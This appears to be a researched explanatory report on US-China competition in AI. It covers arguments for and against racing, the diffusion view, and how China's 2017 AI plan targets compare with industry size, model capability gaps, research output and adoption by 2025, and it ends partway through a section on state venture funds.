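# Global competition in AI: national targets, research races, and their effects on speed and safety

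## What is meant by an AI race, and the main views of it

An AI race is a contest to build or use artificial intelligence in which being first, or ahead, brings a reward that rivals lose. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American talk of such a race with China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and American defence and technology circles became alarmed. The race has since become official policy in Washington. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) carries the heading "Winning the Race" and compares the contest to the space race.

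People disagree about whether national targets and rivalry speed up AI research, and whether rivalry makes AI less safe. They also disagree about how speed and safety change when scientists keep sharing papers and models across borders.

### Three contests under one word

In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. A third contest is often called an AI race too.

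Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, compete to have the best model, and the winner gets customers, investors and researchers. States compete for the lead, which in practice means that firms in their jurisdiction own the best models and the chips to run them. Economies compete for the widest use of AI in factories, hospitals and offices.

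The definition of a race fits competition for the lead in AI best, competition for customers less well, and competition over use least. Only one state can hold the lead at a time. Firms partly compete for the same customers, though a growing market can support several of them. Use is usually not exclusive, since a Chinese hospital that reads scans with AI takes nothing away from an American one. Competition over use becomes a race only where something exclusive is at stake, such as whose chips and standards the rest of the world builds on.

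A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Building one takes compute, meaning the chips and running time that developers use to train and operate models. Compute is expensive. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the total that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 at $650 billion. Governments can also restrict access to compute through export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips or chip-making tools to named countries. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on China in October 2022.

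An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Open-weight models and distillation may each help a country or company that is behind to narrow the capability gap, which is how far its best model trails another's, usually measured in months. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across an economy, as distinct from its invention.

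Much of the argument is about AI more powerful than this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI.

### One developer or the whole field

The claim that competition speeds up AI can mean that a developer works faster because a rival is close behind, or that the whole field reaches a given capability sooner than it would have without the rivalry. People often mistakenly treat evidence for one meaning as evidence for the other.

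If a laboratory hires thirty researchers away from a competitor, the laboratory speeds up and the competitor slows down, but the field has the same number of researchers. If a company hears that a rival will launch in June and releases in May a model it had planned to test until August, the public gets the model three months earlier, but the research behind it is no further along. Rivals who work in secret may also repeat each other's experiments, which wastes the field's time even though everyone is hurrying.

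A visible race may speed up the field even if no single developer works any harder, because it can draw in money, students and chip factories that would have gone elsewhere. Export controls can widen one country's lead purely by slowing the other, so a wider lead is not evidence that either country has sped up.

### The case for keeping the lead

*America's AI Action Plan* says the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will "set global AI standards" and gain economically and militarily. The argument is that if most of the world builds on American chips and models, the United States gets the revenue and the influence. The plan's official summary adds that the United States should turn its present lead into a lasting alliance and prevent adversaries from "free-riding" on American investment. On these grounds, the administration supports lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, AI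 exports to allies and stricter enforcement of chip controls. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a stronger claim in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, who could fit a century of weapons development into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can be. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. In his view, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and might even let whoever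 held it destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. He fears what a dictator would do with such power, because robotic police and soldiers would not mutiny and the usual ways in which dictatorships end would disappear.

For safety, the most important part of Aschenbrenner's argument is that a lead gives developers time. They may need to stop for six months in the middle of the most dangerous period, or divert much of their compute to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A country could do this and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a treaty to hold while the race is close, since a short burst of cheating could win everything. He proposes getting well ahead first, then offering China a deal once it can see that it will lose.

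This is probably the strongest argument on this side, because the usual reason for slowing down becomes a reason for hurrying. But a lead over China provides extra time only if the leading American companies are willing to use it, and each of them has other American companies close behind. The country could be two years ahead while its leading company is only a few weeks ahead of its nearest domestic rival.

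The military premise is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear forces. They also cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Aschenbrenner partly agrees about espionage. He considers security at American laboratories so weak that China could steal the key algorithms, and he wants the laboratories locked down for that reason. He also has a financial stake in the outcome. According to Transformer, he launched a hedge fund soon after publishing, and it invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

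### The case against racing

Opponents of racing also start from the importance of time. If the first to finish wins the prize, any precaution that takes time lowers a competitor's chance of winning, and each competitor has a reason to skip it for fear that the others will. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this mathematically, with competing teams trading safety for speed.

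In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) applied the worry to policy and looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration rather than racing. They distinguished a race from talk of a race and covered the risks of both, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Talk can do damage by itself because a government that believes its rival is racing may start to race, whether or not the rival is.

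Rendall and colleagues describe three ways in which a race to superintelligence could go badly for a country that enters it. The country might lose the race. It might end up in a war, since nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and states that fear a sudden shift in power have sometimes struck first. Or it might win and then lose control of what it has built. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The third would harm the winner and the loser alike, so a lead protects against it only if the leader uses that lead to solve the problem of control.

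Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, has since gone further and disputed that China is racing at all. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He calls the story of a US-China race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because such a story can bring about the race it describes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also argues that the existing race to AGI is mostly among companies headquartered in the US. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a race to AGI has begun.

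There is a little evidence of how that could happen. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. A single remark is far from enough to show that American language has changed Chinese policy.

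The Transformer article, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, also describes who has gained from the race story. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Such cases are good reason for suspicion, but a profitable warning can still be true, and only evidence about China can settle whether this one is.

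The serious difficulty for this side is what to do if the rival does not hold back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called this the toughest dilemma in his September 2026 proposal to slow the pace of AI, and he treats the size of the American lead as the limit on how far democracies can slow down. Rendall and colleagues answer that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though that could change. They want the United States to improve safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking the race it fears.

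### The case that diffusion decides

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes an assumption both sides share, that countries gain most by developing the most advanced AI. He argues that in earlier industrial revolutions, countries gained on their rivals by spreading general-purpose technologies such as electricity through the whole economy, whether or not they had led in inventing them. If he is right about AI too, a few months' lead in building the best model matters little compared with how many firms and workers can use a good enough one.

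Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution applies a similar idea to the present. His *China is running multiple AI races* describes a country competing on model efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products. Chinese developers pursue these goals partly because Beijing wants them to and partly because they are short of chips and capital. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies* acknowledges that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered. Which country is ahead therefore depends on what is measured. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* puts the United States ahead in commercial software and the more sophisticated AI agents, and China ahead in physical AI.

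Analysts at JPMorganChase describe the American and Chinese strategies as rival theories of how to win the competition. The United States is betting that the most capable models will bring an unassailable advantage, while China is betting that wide adoption, cheap open models and AI built into machines will matter more. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, disputes the idea that the race has a finish line. It argues that even if American laboratories reach superintelligence first, Chinese ones will probably follow closely, and that the United States could not keep a monopoly on it, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb.

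The split also exists within the United States. The White House identifies the main bottleneck as slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, and it backs open-weight models partly because they could become global standards. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. The Action Plan and Aschenbrenner's essay both call for an American lead, but the plan aims for American technology to be used everywhere, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach superintelligence with time to spare.

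The diffusion argument could fail if superintelligence arrives abruptly. If AI systems come to do most of the research that produces the next AI systems, a small lead might grow very fast. The history of electricity would then be a poor guide, because electricity did not improve itself. Ding's argument is strongest if AI keeps behaving like other general-purpose technologies, and Aschenbrenner denies that it will.

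### How the contest looks from China

Chinese officials reject the American description. Responding to the American debate about slowing down, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" serve no one's interests and hamper global governance of AI. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, reports his remarks and the views of several Chinese commentators.

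These commentators are blunter than the spokesman. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, says that a front-runner struggling to stay ahead naturally wants everyone else to slow down, and predicts that no company will really do so. Li Yong, a trade researcher, regards the safety warnings as cover for companies whose enormous investments have failed to give them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, of an academy for trade research, says Americans think in zero-sum terms and expect others to treat them as they would treat others. The commentators believe that both the Americans who want to slow down and the Americans who refuse to are trying to contain China.

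China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It focuses on applying AI across industries. The March 2026 five-year plan does include a cautiously worded promise to "explore development paths" for general AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's chief economic planning body, has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has not moved to gather the country's compute in one place, as a large state-led AGI project would require.

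This evidence fits the diffusion view well and supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts about a Chinese sprint, but it has limits. A government that was racing in secret would be unlikely to say so, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, though with far less money than their American counterparts. The official line also suits a country that trails at the frontier and would gain from open exchange and looser chip controls. Even the *Global Times* article that criticises zero-sum thinking reports, with some satisfaction, that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk to 2.7 per cent.

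### Where the views predict different things

Advocates of keeping the lead and advocates of refusing to race both expect developers to cut corners when a rival is close, so evidence of this would not settle their disagreement. They disagree about what happens when the lead is comfortable. If Aschenbrenner is right, developers and governments that are well ahead can be expected to use some of that lead for safety, by delaying releases or moving compute to alignment. If they always use it to get further ahead, his main safety argument fails in practice.

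The two sides also make different predictions about China. Aschenbrenner predicts that the Chinese leadership will "wake up" to AGI as AI grows more capable and will then mount an all-out effort, regardless of what Americans say. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about a self-fulfilling story implies that Chinese efforts at the frontier would respond to American declarations and chip controls, and would stay modest without provocation. The order of American and Chinese actions could therefore help show which view is right, though both countries might be reacting to the same advance in technology.

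The diffusion view makes the predictions about the capability gap that are most at risk of being proved wrong. If it is right, followers should keep catching up at modest cost, and a gap of a few months should have little effect on productivity, exports or military strength, while differences in adoption should have a large effect. If Aschenbrenner is right, the gap should instead start to widen by itself once AI does much of the research, and second place should be worth less each year.

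The Action Plan's argument about speed depends on the claim that lighter rules and quicker building make American developers faster. This could be true even if the field as a whole moved no faster. The case for restraint depends on the broader claim that the field would reach dangerous capabilities later if the rivalry eased. If rivalry mostly changes where researchers work and when systems are released, easing it would delay those capabilities very little, although it might still give developers more time for testing.

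## China's 2025 target and what had been achieved by then

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) on 20 July 2017, and the plan alarmed Washington. It set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The 2025 deadline has passed, so the goals can now be compared with what China had achieved by then, although several are worded so loosely that China could hardly have missed them.

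### What the plan promised

The State Council wanted Chinese AI to be level with the most advanced countries by 2020. It wanted major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, with some technologies and applications leading the world. It wanted China to lead in theory, technology and applications by 2030, and to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation.

Each deadline also has two targets in yuan, one for the "core" AI industry and a larger one for the related industries that AI stimulates.

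| Deadline | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The headline and opening sentence of Caixin's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) dated the goal of general leadership five years too early, although later paragraphs gave the right dates. The State Council promised a lead in only some technologies and applications by 2025. It wanted the industry to enter the high-value end of global supply chains by that year and to reach world-leading competitiveness by 2030. The 2030 goal is also ambiguous in Chinese, because the adjective *zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major" and Chinese has no articles. One translator can therefore write "the world's primary AI innovation center" where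 Caixin has "a major center".

Even the 2025 goal of leading the world in some technologies was a safe one, because the State Council claimed in the same 2017 document that China already led in voice and visual recognition. It also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lacked high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. These weaknesses are probably a better measure of progress by 2025 than the goals are, because they were things China still lacked in 2017.

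*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) warned against treating the plan as a moonshot, which has an outcome anyone can verify. Rogier Creemers thought the plan was closer to a child's Christmas list, with little about how to achieve its goals except by spending money. He suspected that some phrases were meant to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy, but he still expected the government to put considerable resources behind the plan. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster expected private companies to bring China to the forefront in several applications by 2030, whether or not a government plan made the difference.

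### The size of the industry

By official figures, China passed its 2025 target of 400 billion yuan for the core AI industry more than three years early. In June 2022 Xiao Yaqing, then the industry minister, announced that the industry had exceeded that amount, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). A later minister, Li Lecheng, put the 2025 figure at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $174 billion, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and more than the 2030 target.

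The official figures differ slightly. A national industry conference put the 2025 total at only "over 1 trillion" yuan, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Caixin's *China’s AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026) shows that the 1.2 trillion figure was still an estimate in January 2026, and the industry was expected to pass that mark only in 2026, according to an article on the website of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). All of these figures are above the 400 billion yuan target, so the differences are less of a problem than what the total includes.

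The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, divides China's AI industry into applications, infrastructure, and models and frameworks. Frameworks are the software that developers use to build models. TechNode (2025) gives CAICT's amounts for 2024, and Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) gives its growth rates for 2025. Applying the growth rates to the 2024 amounts gives the size of each part in 2025.

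| Part of the industry | 2024, billion yuan | Growth in 2025 | 2025, billion yuan (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 566.5 | 22% | 691 |
| Infrastructure | 309.9 | 59% | 493 |
| Models and frameworks | 31.5 | 189% | 91 |
| Total | 907.9 | 40% | 1,275 |

The result fits the official total, so CAICT seems to have counted the same things in both years. But more than half of the money comes from applications, and TechNode attributes their growth to AI-equipped smartphones, computers and connected cars. A phone that nobody would have called an AI product in 2017 may count as one now because it has an AI assistant. If its whole price is included, the total grows even if nobody does more AI research. Caixin's 2017 article quoted an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for the industry that year. If 15.2 billion and 1.27 trillion measured the same thing, the industry would have grown more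 than eightyfold in eight years. Much of that growth is surely real, but some probably comes from relabelling products as AI.

In the plan, the State Council set the yuan targets without defining the "core" industry, so it is unclear whether such products count. It took a broad view of the sector, listing robots, self-driving vehicles and virtual reality among the AI industries it wanted to develop. Even without applications, infrastructure and models come to about 584 billion yuan, well over the 400 billion target. Only a count limited to models and frameworks, at about 91 billion, would fall short. China therefore probably met the target on any reasonable definition, with a core industry between one and a half and three times the target size.

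Chinese statisticians acknowledge the lack of a standard for measuring AI. In *Research on Statistics and Accounting of Artificial Intelligence*, Peng, Peng and Chen (2022) found no common way of accounting for AI in China or abroad. In *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, Zhu, Geng and He (2026), one of whom works at the national statistics bureau's research institute, still found no generally accepted definition of AI. They exclude the use of AI in other industries until they can measure it. But their core AI industry includes chip design, basic software, drones and robots, and its data services include e-books, online music, films and games. To find more companies, they search business descriptions for 110 keywords, including "database" and "blockchain", and ask government departments to confirm the matches.

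When Zhu and colleagues applied this method to one region, they found that revenue grew by 11.6 per cent in 2024, about half of CAICT's 24 per cent for the whole country. Profits fell by 2.1 per cent, and companies providing computing power made losses. A single region can differ from the country, so this doesn't refute CAICT's figure, but it suggests that the growth rate may depend heavily on which companies are counted. CAICT has since led the drafting of two standards for defining the sector and identifying AI companies, so the official figure for 2025 came before any common definition of the sector.

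Local targets are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) sets a 2026 goal for one city that is larger than the national target for 2025. On CAICT's count, 550 billion yuan would be more than two-fifths of last year's national industry. That is possible, because five regions, including Beijing, have over 80 per cent of the industry, but the city may also be counting more activity as AI than CAICT does.

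Neither Li nor CAICT gave a figure for related industries, which had a target of 5 trillion yuan, when they announced the 2025 results. None of these totals would show how good Chinese AI is, because a country can sell many AI phones while its best models trail foreign ones.

### The capability gap

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from a clear lag to near parity. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of this index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison extends to the plan's 2025 deadline, as it includes GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December.

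Stanford University's AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to an AI-generated digest that Caixin (2026) published in April. The digest describes the gap as largely closed. The *Global Times* reported the same figure with satisfaction.

A lead of seven months and a gap of 2.7 per cent could both be true of the same two models, because a small percentage need not mean a small difference when a scale has an arbitrary zero. One such scale is a rating calculated from people's votes between two models' answers, much as chess federations rate players from their results. On the usual scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win a share of the votes equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a model with a 40-point lead should win about 56 per cent. If both ratings are near 1,500, those 40 points are a gap of 2.7 per cent. Adding 1,000 points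 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing the predicted votes.

A gap measured in months has a different weakness: it depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. At that pace, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points. For models without such reasoning, the pace was 6 points a year, so an 8-point gap would have been a lag of 16 months. A country can therefore fall further behind in ability while its lag in months stays the same.

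The estimated lag also depends on which models are compared, because companies release models at intervals and progress comes in jumps. Suppose American companies release a model scoring 140 in January and another scoring 150 in July, and a Chinese company reaches 145 the following January. The lag is 12 months if measured from the release of the weaker American model, six months if measured from the release of the stronger one, and nine months if measured from the point where a straight line between the two American scores reaches 145. The blogger scaling01 describes these options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers smooth lines.

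A newer figure has the same difficulty. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, but at 14 points a year, 8 points should take almost seven months. The leaders may have moved unusually fast in that period, or the jumps between releases may affect the two averages differently. The figure also compares open models with closed ones, and American companies release open-weight models too, so it does not show that China is now four months behind.

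Counts of models are less informative than any of these measures. By July 2025 China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, more than any other country, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). That total gives minor models the same weight as frontier ones. Of the models the AI Index lists as notable, 50 are from the United States and 30 from China, according to Caixin's digest.

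CAICT describes Chinese models fairly soberly in its annual industry report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026). It observes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Ant Group's Ling-1T each have about a trillion parameters, but that none brought a leap like OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. CAICT concludes that making models bigger will bring little qualitative change in the short run. Another possible explanation for the missing leap is that Chinese companies had less compute, partly because of American chip controls. The same report describes American companies moving from clusters of 100,000 chips towards clusters of a million. Elon Musk's xAI already had about 230,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus cluster and was building a second cluster, with 550,000 in its first phase.

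By the end of 2025, China had not taken the lead in general-purpose models, but the State Council had never promised that it would by then. China had also not fallen too far behind to catch up. Its lag stayed between four and 14 months for three years, which fits the diffusion view better than the idea of a self-reinforcing lead. However, most of that period came before AI systems did much AI research, so Aschenbrenner's prediction has barely been tested.

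### Breakthroughs in theory

The promise of major breakthroughs in basic theory is the hardest to check, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a breakthrough. By volume, Chinese research has done very well. In 2017 the State Council ranked China second for AI papers and patents. China now ranks first for publications, with 41 per cent of the top papers, according to Caixin's digest of the AI Index, and has 60 per cent of the world's AI patents, according to the article from the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

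These numbers are weak evidence of new theory. Companies and universities file patents for many reasons, including subsidies and promotions, and a patent need not be useful. Citations are better evidence that other researchers found a paper useful, but they take years to build up, and a popular dataset can get more of them than a new idea. Neither count includes what companies keep secret. If the best American laboratories publish less to protect their methods, China's share of papers will rise without any decline in American research.

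Named advances are more informative. The clearest Chinese example is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek for reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good answers. CAICT reports that GRPO has become the most widely used algorithm for the reinforcement learning of large models. The model answers the same question several times, and a program or another model gives each answer a score. GRPO then compares each score with the others in its group:

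advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If two of four answers to a maths problem are right and score 1, and the other two score 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. The right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. GRPO uses less memory and computing than an older method, which needs a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be.

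CAICT also lists new forms of sparse attention from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and ModelBest. In standard attention, a model relates each piece of a text to every other piece, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples this part of the computation. With sparse attention, the model relates each piece to only some of the others.

Both advances are original, and GRPO's popularity suggests that it has influenced the field, even allowing for a government institute's interest in praising Chinese work. By 2025, at least in core algorithms, China had the kind of original work that the State Council said it lacked in 2017. But these advances are mostly ways to get similar results with less computing. It is hard to find a Chinese advance from this period that changed how researchers understand AI, which "basic theory" seems to require.

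The State Council had also expected the breakthroughs to come from other areas of research. Its plan named eight areas of basic theory, including swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing for AI, but not large language models. The section on language technology begins with the analysis of short texts and with text mining across languages. Deep reinforcement learning does appear under machine learning, though the English translation calls it "deep intensive learning". The Chinese work that attracted most attention by 2025 came from companies building large language models, which the plan had not singled out. It is hard to blame the planners, since almost nobody in July 2017 foresaw how important these models would become. But a detailed list of research topics for the next 13 years was always likely to leave out a development like this.

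### Fields in which China can claim to lead

Open-weight models are the best candidate in software. Li said that Chinese models had ranked first in the world for downloads of open-source models over the past year, and according to the article from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, they have been downloaded more than 10 billion times in total. One developer can download the same model many times, so these figures don't show how many users the models have. Still, ranking first is good evidence that developers choose Chinese models when they want one they can run themselves.

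China may well lead the world in building humanoid robots, but the case that it leads in robot intelligence is weak. Caixin's digest puts China ahead in robots, and Li counted more than 300 humanoid products from Chinese companies. But the digest also reports a success rate of only 12 per cent for robots in real-world tasks. According to CAICT, people still use humanoid robots mainly for teaching, research, performances and reception desks. The institute cites a common view in the industry that robots will need at least a million hours of data on real behaviour to develop general physical skills, and says developers have far less. Nobody yet has a humanoid robot that can do most household or factory work.

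China also has a fair claim to lead in the quantity of AI research, with the reservations above. Any country would find it hard to defend a claim to lead in AI as a whole. Triolo and Webster made this point in 2017, observing that much AI depends on the language, culture and place its data come from. A company with the best language technology for Chinese speakers may not have a product it can sell in Brazil.

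### Competition on cost and use

Chinese developers compete on cost and reliability as well as test scores. CAICT credits DeepSeek with showing, in early 2025, that a developer with limited resources could get high performance at low cost by designing the model, software and use of hardware together. Because DeepSeek had released the model's weights, other platforms could offer the same model and had to compete on price, speed and reliability. Across 11 Chinese platforms offering DeepSeek-R1 that CAICT monitored, the average share of requests that succeeded rose from 87 to 99 per cent between February and September 2025, and the wait for the first piece of an answer fell from about three seconds to one.

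CAICT also tested R1 on Chinese chips and found that, on some of them, the model was roughly as accurate as in DeepSeek's published results, which used Nvidia's H800. This matters more for using existing models than for developing frontier ones, because a chip that runs an existing model well may still be a poor choice for training the next one.

ByteDance already handles an amount of AI use comparable with Google's. AI companies measure use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to CAICT, ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, processed about 30 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, and Google processed about 42 trillion. Much of ByteDance's total probably comes from its own apps, because CAICT expected all the outside customers of China's public clouds to use only about 2,000 trillion tokens in all of 2025. At its October rate, Volcano Engine would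 process that many in 67 days. Tokens are only a rough measure of usefulness, because a model that reasons at length may use ten times as many as another to reach the same answer.

A company can do well in this kind of competition with a model several months behind the frontier if the model is cheap and good enough.

### From building AI to using it

The government's newer targets also concern the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set a goal for AI agents and new-generation smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The goal for 2035 is for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy". The initiative, also known as AI Plus or AI+, covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. An official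 of the National Development and Reform Commission called the next one to two years a "critical window" for deployment, according to Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025), and the commission promised more detailed plans for each sector.

Like the yuan targets of 2017, these targets are poorly defined, because the State Council did not say what the percentages refer to. The devices it means include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. If 70 per cent is the share of new phones with AI features, China could reach it simply because people replace their phones. If it is the share of companies that give real work to AI agents, the goal is very ambitious. Li reported that by the end of 2025 a little over 30 per cent of manufacturers with annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI. That is a substantial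 share and goes some way towards the wide use in manufacturing that was the 2017 plan's goal for 2025, but it is well short of 70 per cent. "Adopted" could also mean anything from one quality-control camera to an entirely new production line.

The 2017 plan also called for the first AI laws, ethical norms and ways of assessing AI security by 2025, a part of the goal that gets less attention. In the AI Plus document of August 2025, the State Council asked officials to improve the existing systems for security assessment and for registering AI services, and to press on with legislation. China evidently had a working system of controls by the deadline but still had legislation to finish. This probably counts as success, since the plan had asked only for an "initial establishment" of these things.

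In 2017 the State Council set numerical targets for the AI industry's sales, and in 2025 it set them for the spread of devices and agents. This was a change of emphasis, since the 2017 plan already covered applications in farming, medicine and city government, and AI Plus still calls for basic research, better chips and very large computing clusters. Neither plan set a numerical target for how capable Chinese models should be, or a date for overtaking American ones.

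The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and went before the national legislature in March 2026, promises only to explore ways of developing general AI. The government's work report to the same session called for large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors and for new "hyper-scale" computing clusters. Companies could use those clusters to serve hundreds of millions of users or to train frontier models, so the government may still be trying to catch the leaders despite its emphasis on use.

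## Whether state programmes and chip controls have changed the pace

China's AI industry passed the 2025 sales target in the State Council's plan more than three years early, but this does not prove that the plan worked, because the industry might have grown just as fast without it. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, a month before the plan came out, and demand for AI has since risen in many countries. Measuring the plan's effect would require knowing what China would have achieved without it, which economists call the counterfactual.

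Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the plan, so economists compare companies or regions that got more government help with similar ones that got less. This comparison removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a worldwide boom, but it also misses any benefit the plan gave to everyone. It can overstate the gain to the whole field, because a favoured company that hires a rival's engineers raises its own output and lowers the rival's.

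### Police contracts that come with data

Some of the best evidence concerns government purchases. A company that runs facial recognition for a police force gets access to footage of many faces, and it can use that footage, or an algorithm trained on it, to make products for shops and offices. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether companies with such access later released more commercial software. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies, searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and counted the software listed for each company in an official register.

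Police forces tend to hire older and better-funded companies, which would probably release more software anyway. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared companies that had all won a police contract. For 387 of them, the first contract came from a prefecture with an above-median number of surveillance cameras per head, and for 532 it came from a prefecture with fewer. Both groups got money, reputation and official contacts, but the first group got much more data. In words, their model is:

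commercial products so far = effect of any police contract + extra effect of a data-rich contract + period effect + company effect + error

The two contract effects can differ in each half-year after the contract. The period effect accounts for anything that affected every company in a given half-year, and the company effect for lasting differences between companies.

Three years after the contract, companies with little data had released about 5.8 more commercial products than just before it, after allowing for period and company effects. Companies with plenty of data had released another 1.9, an increase of 20.2 per cent on their output before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more products for government, so the police work had not crowded out commercial work. The two groups had been on similar paths before their contracts, which supports the idea that the data caused the difference.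 The result held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai or counted only major releases.

The estimate has a standard error of 0.55, so the extra output could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.9 products. The increase did not build steadily. It was about 1.0 products after one year and only 0.5 after 18 months, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A count of registered products is also a poor guide to their quality.

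The study is good evidence that a state can speed up companies by giving them data they could not otherwise get. It cannot isolate the effect of the 2017 plan, because the period effect removes everything that changed for all companies at once, including national policy. The bigger problem in applying the study to the race to build frontier models is that police video is little use for training a model to write code or prove theorems.

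### State money and the investors who follow it

China's state venture funds are a much larger programme. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found 1,863 of them, with total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. Most of the money went through other funds, so the economists followed it through up to four layers of ownership, and traced $184 billion to 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. They identified AI companies by keywords that included "big data" and "automation", so this total is as loosely defined as China's official figures for the size of the industry.

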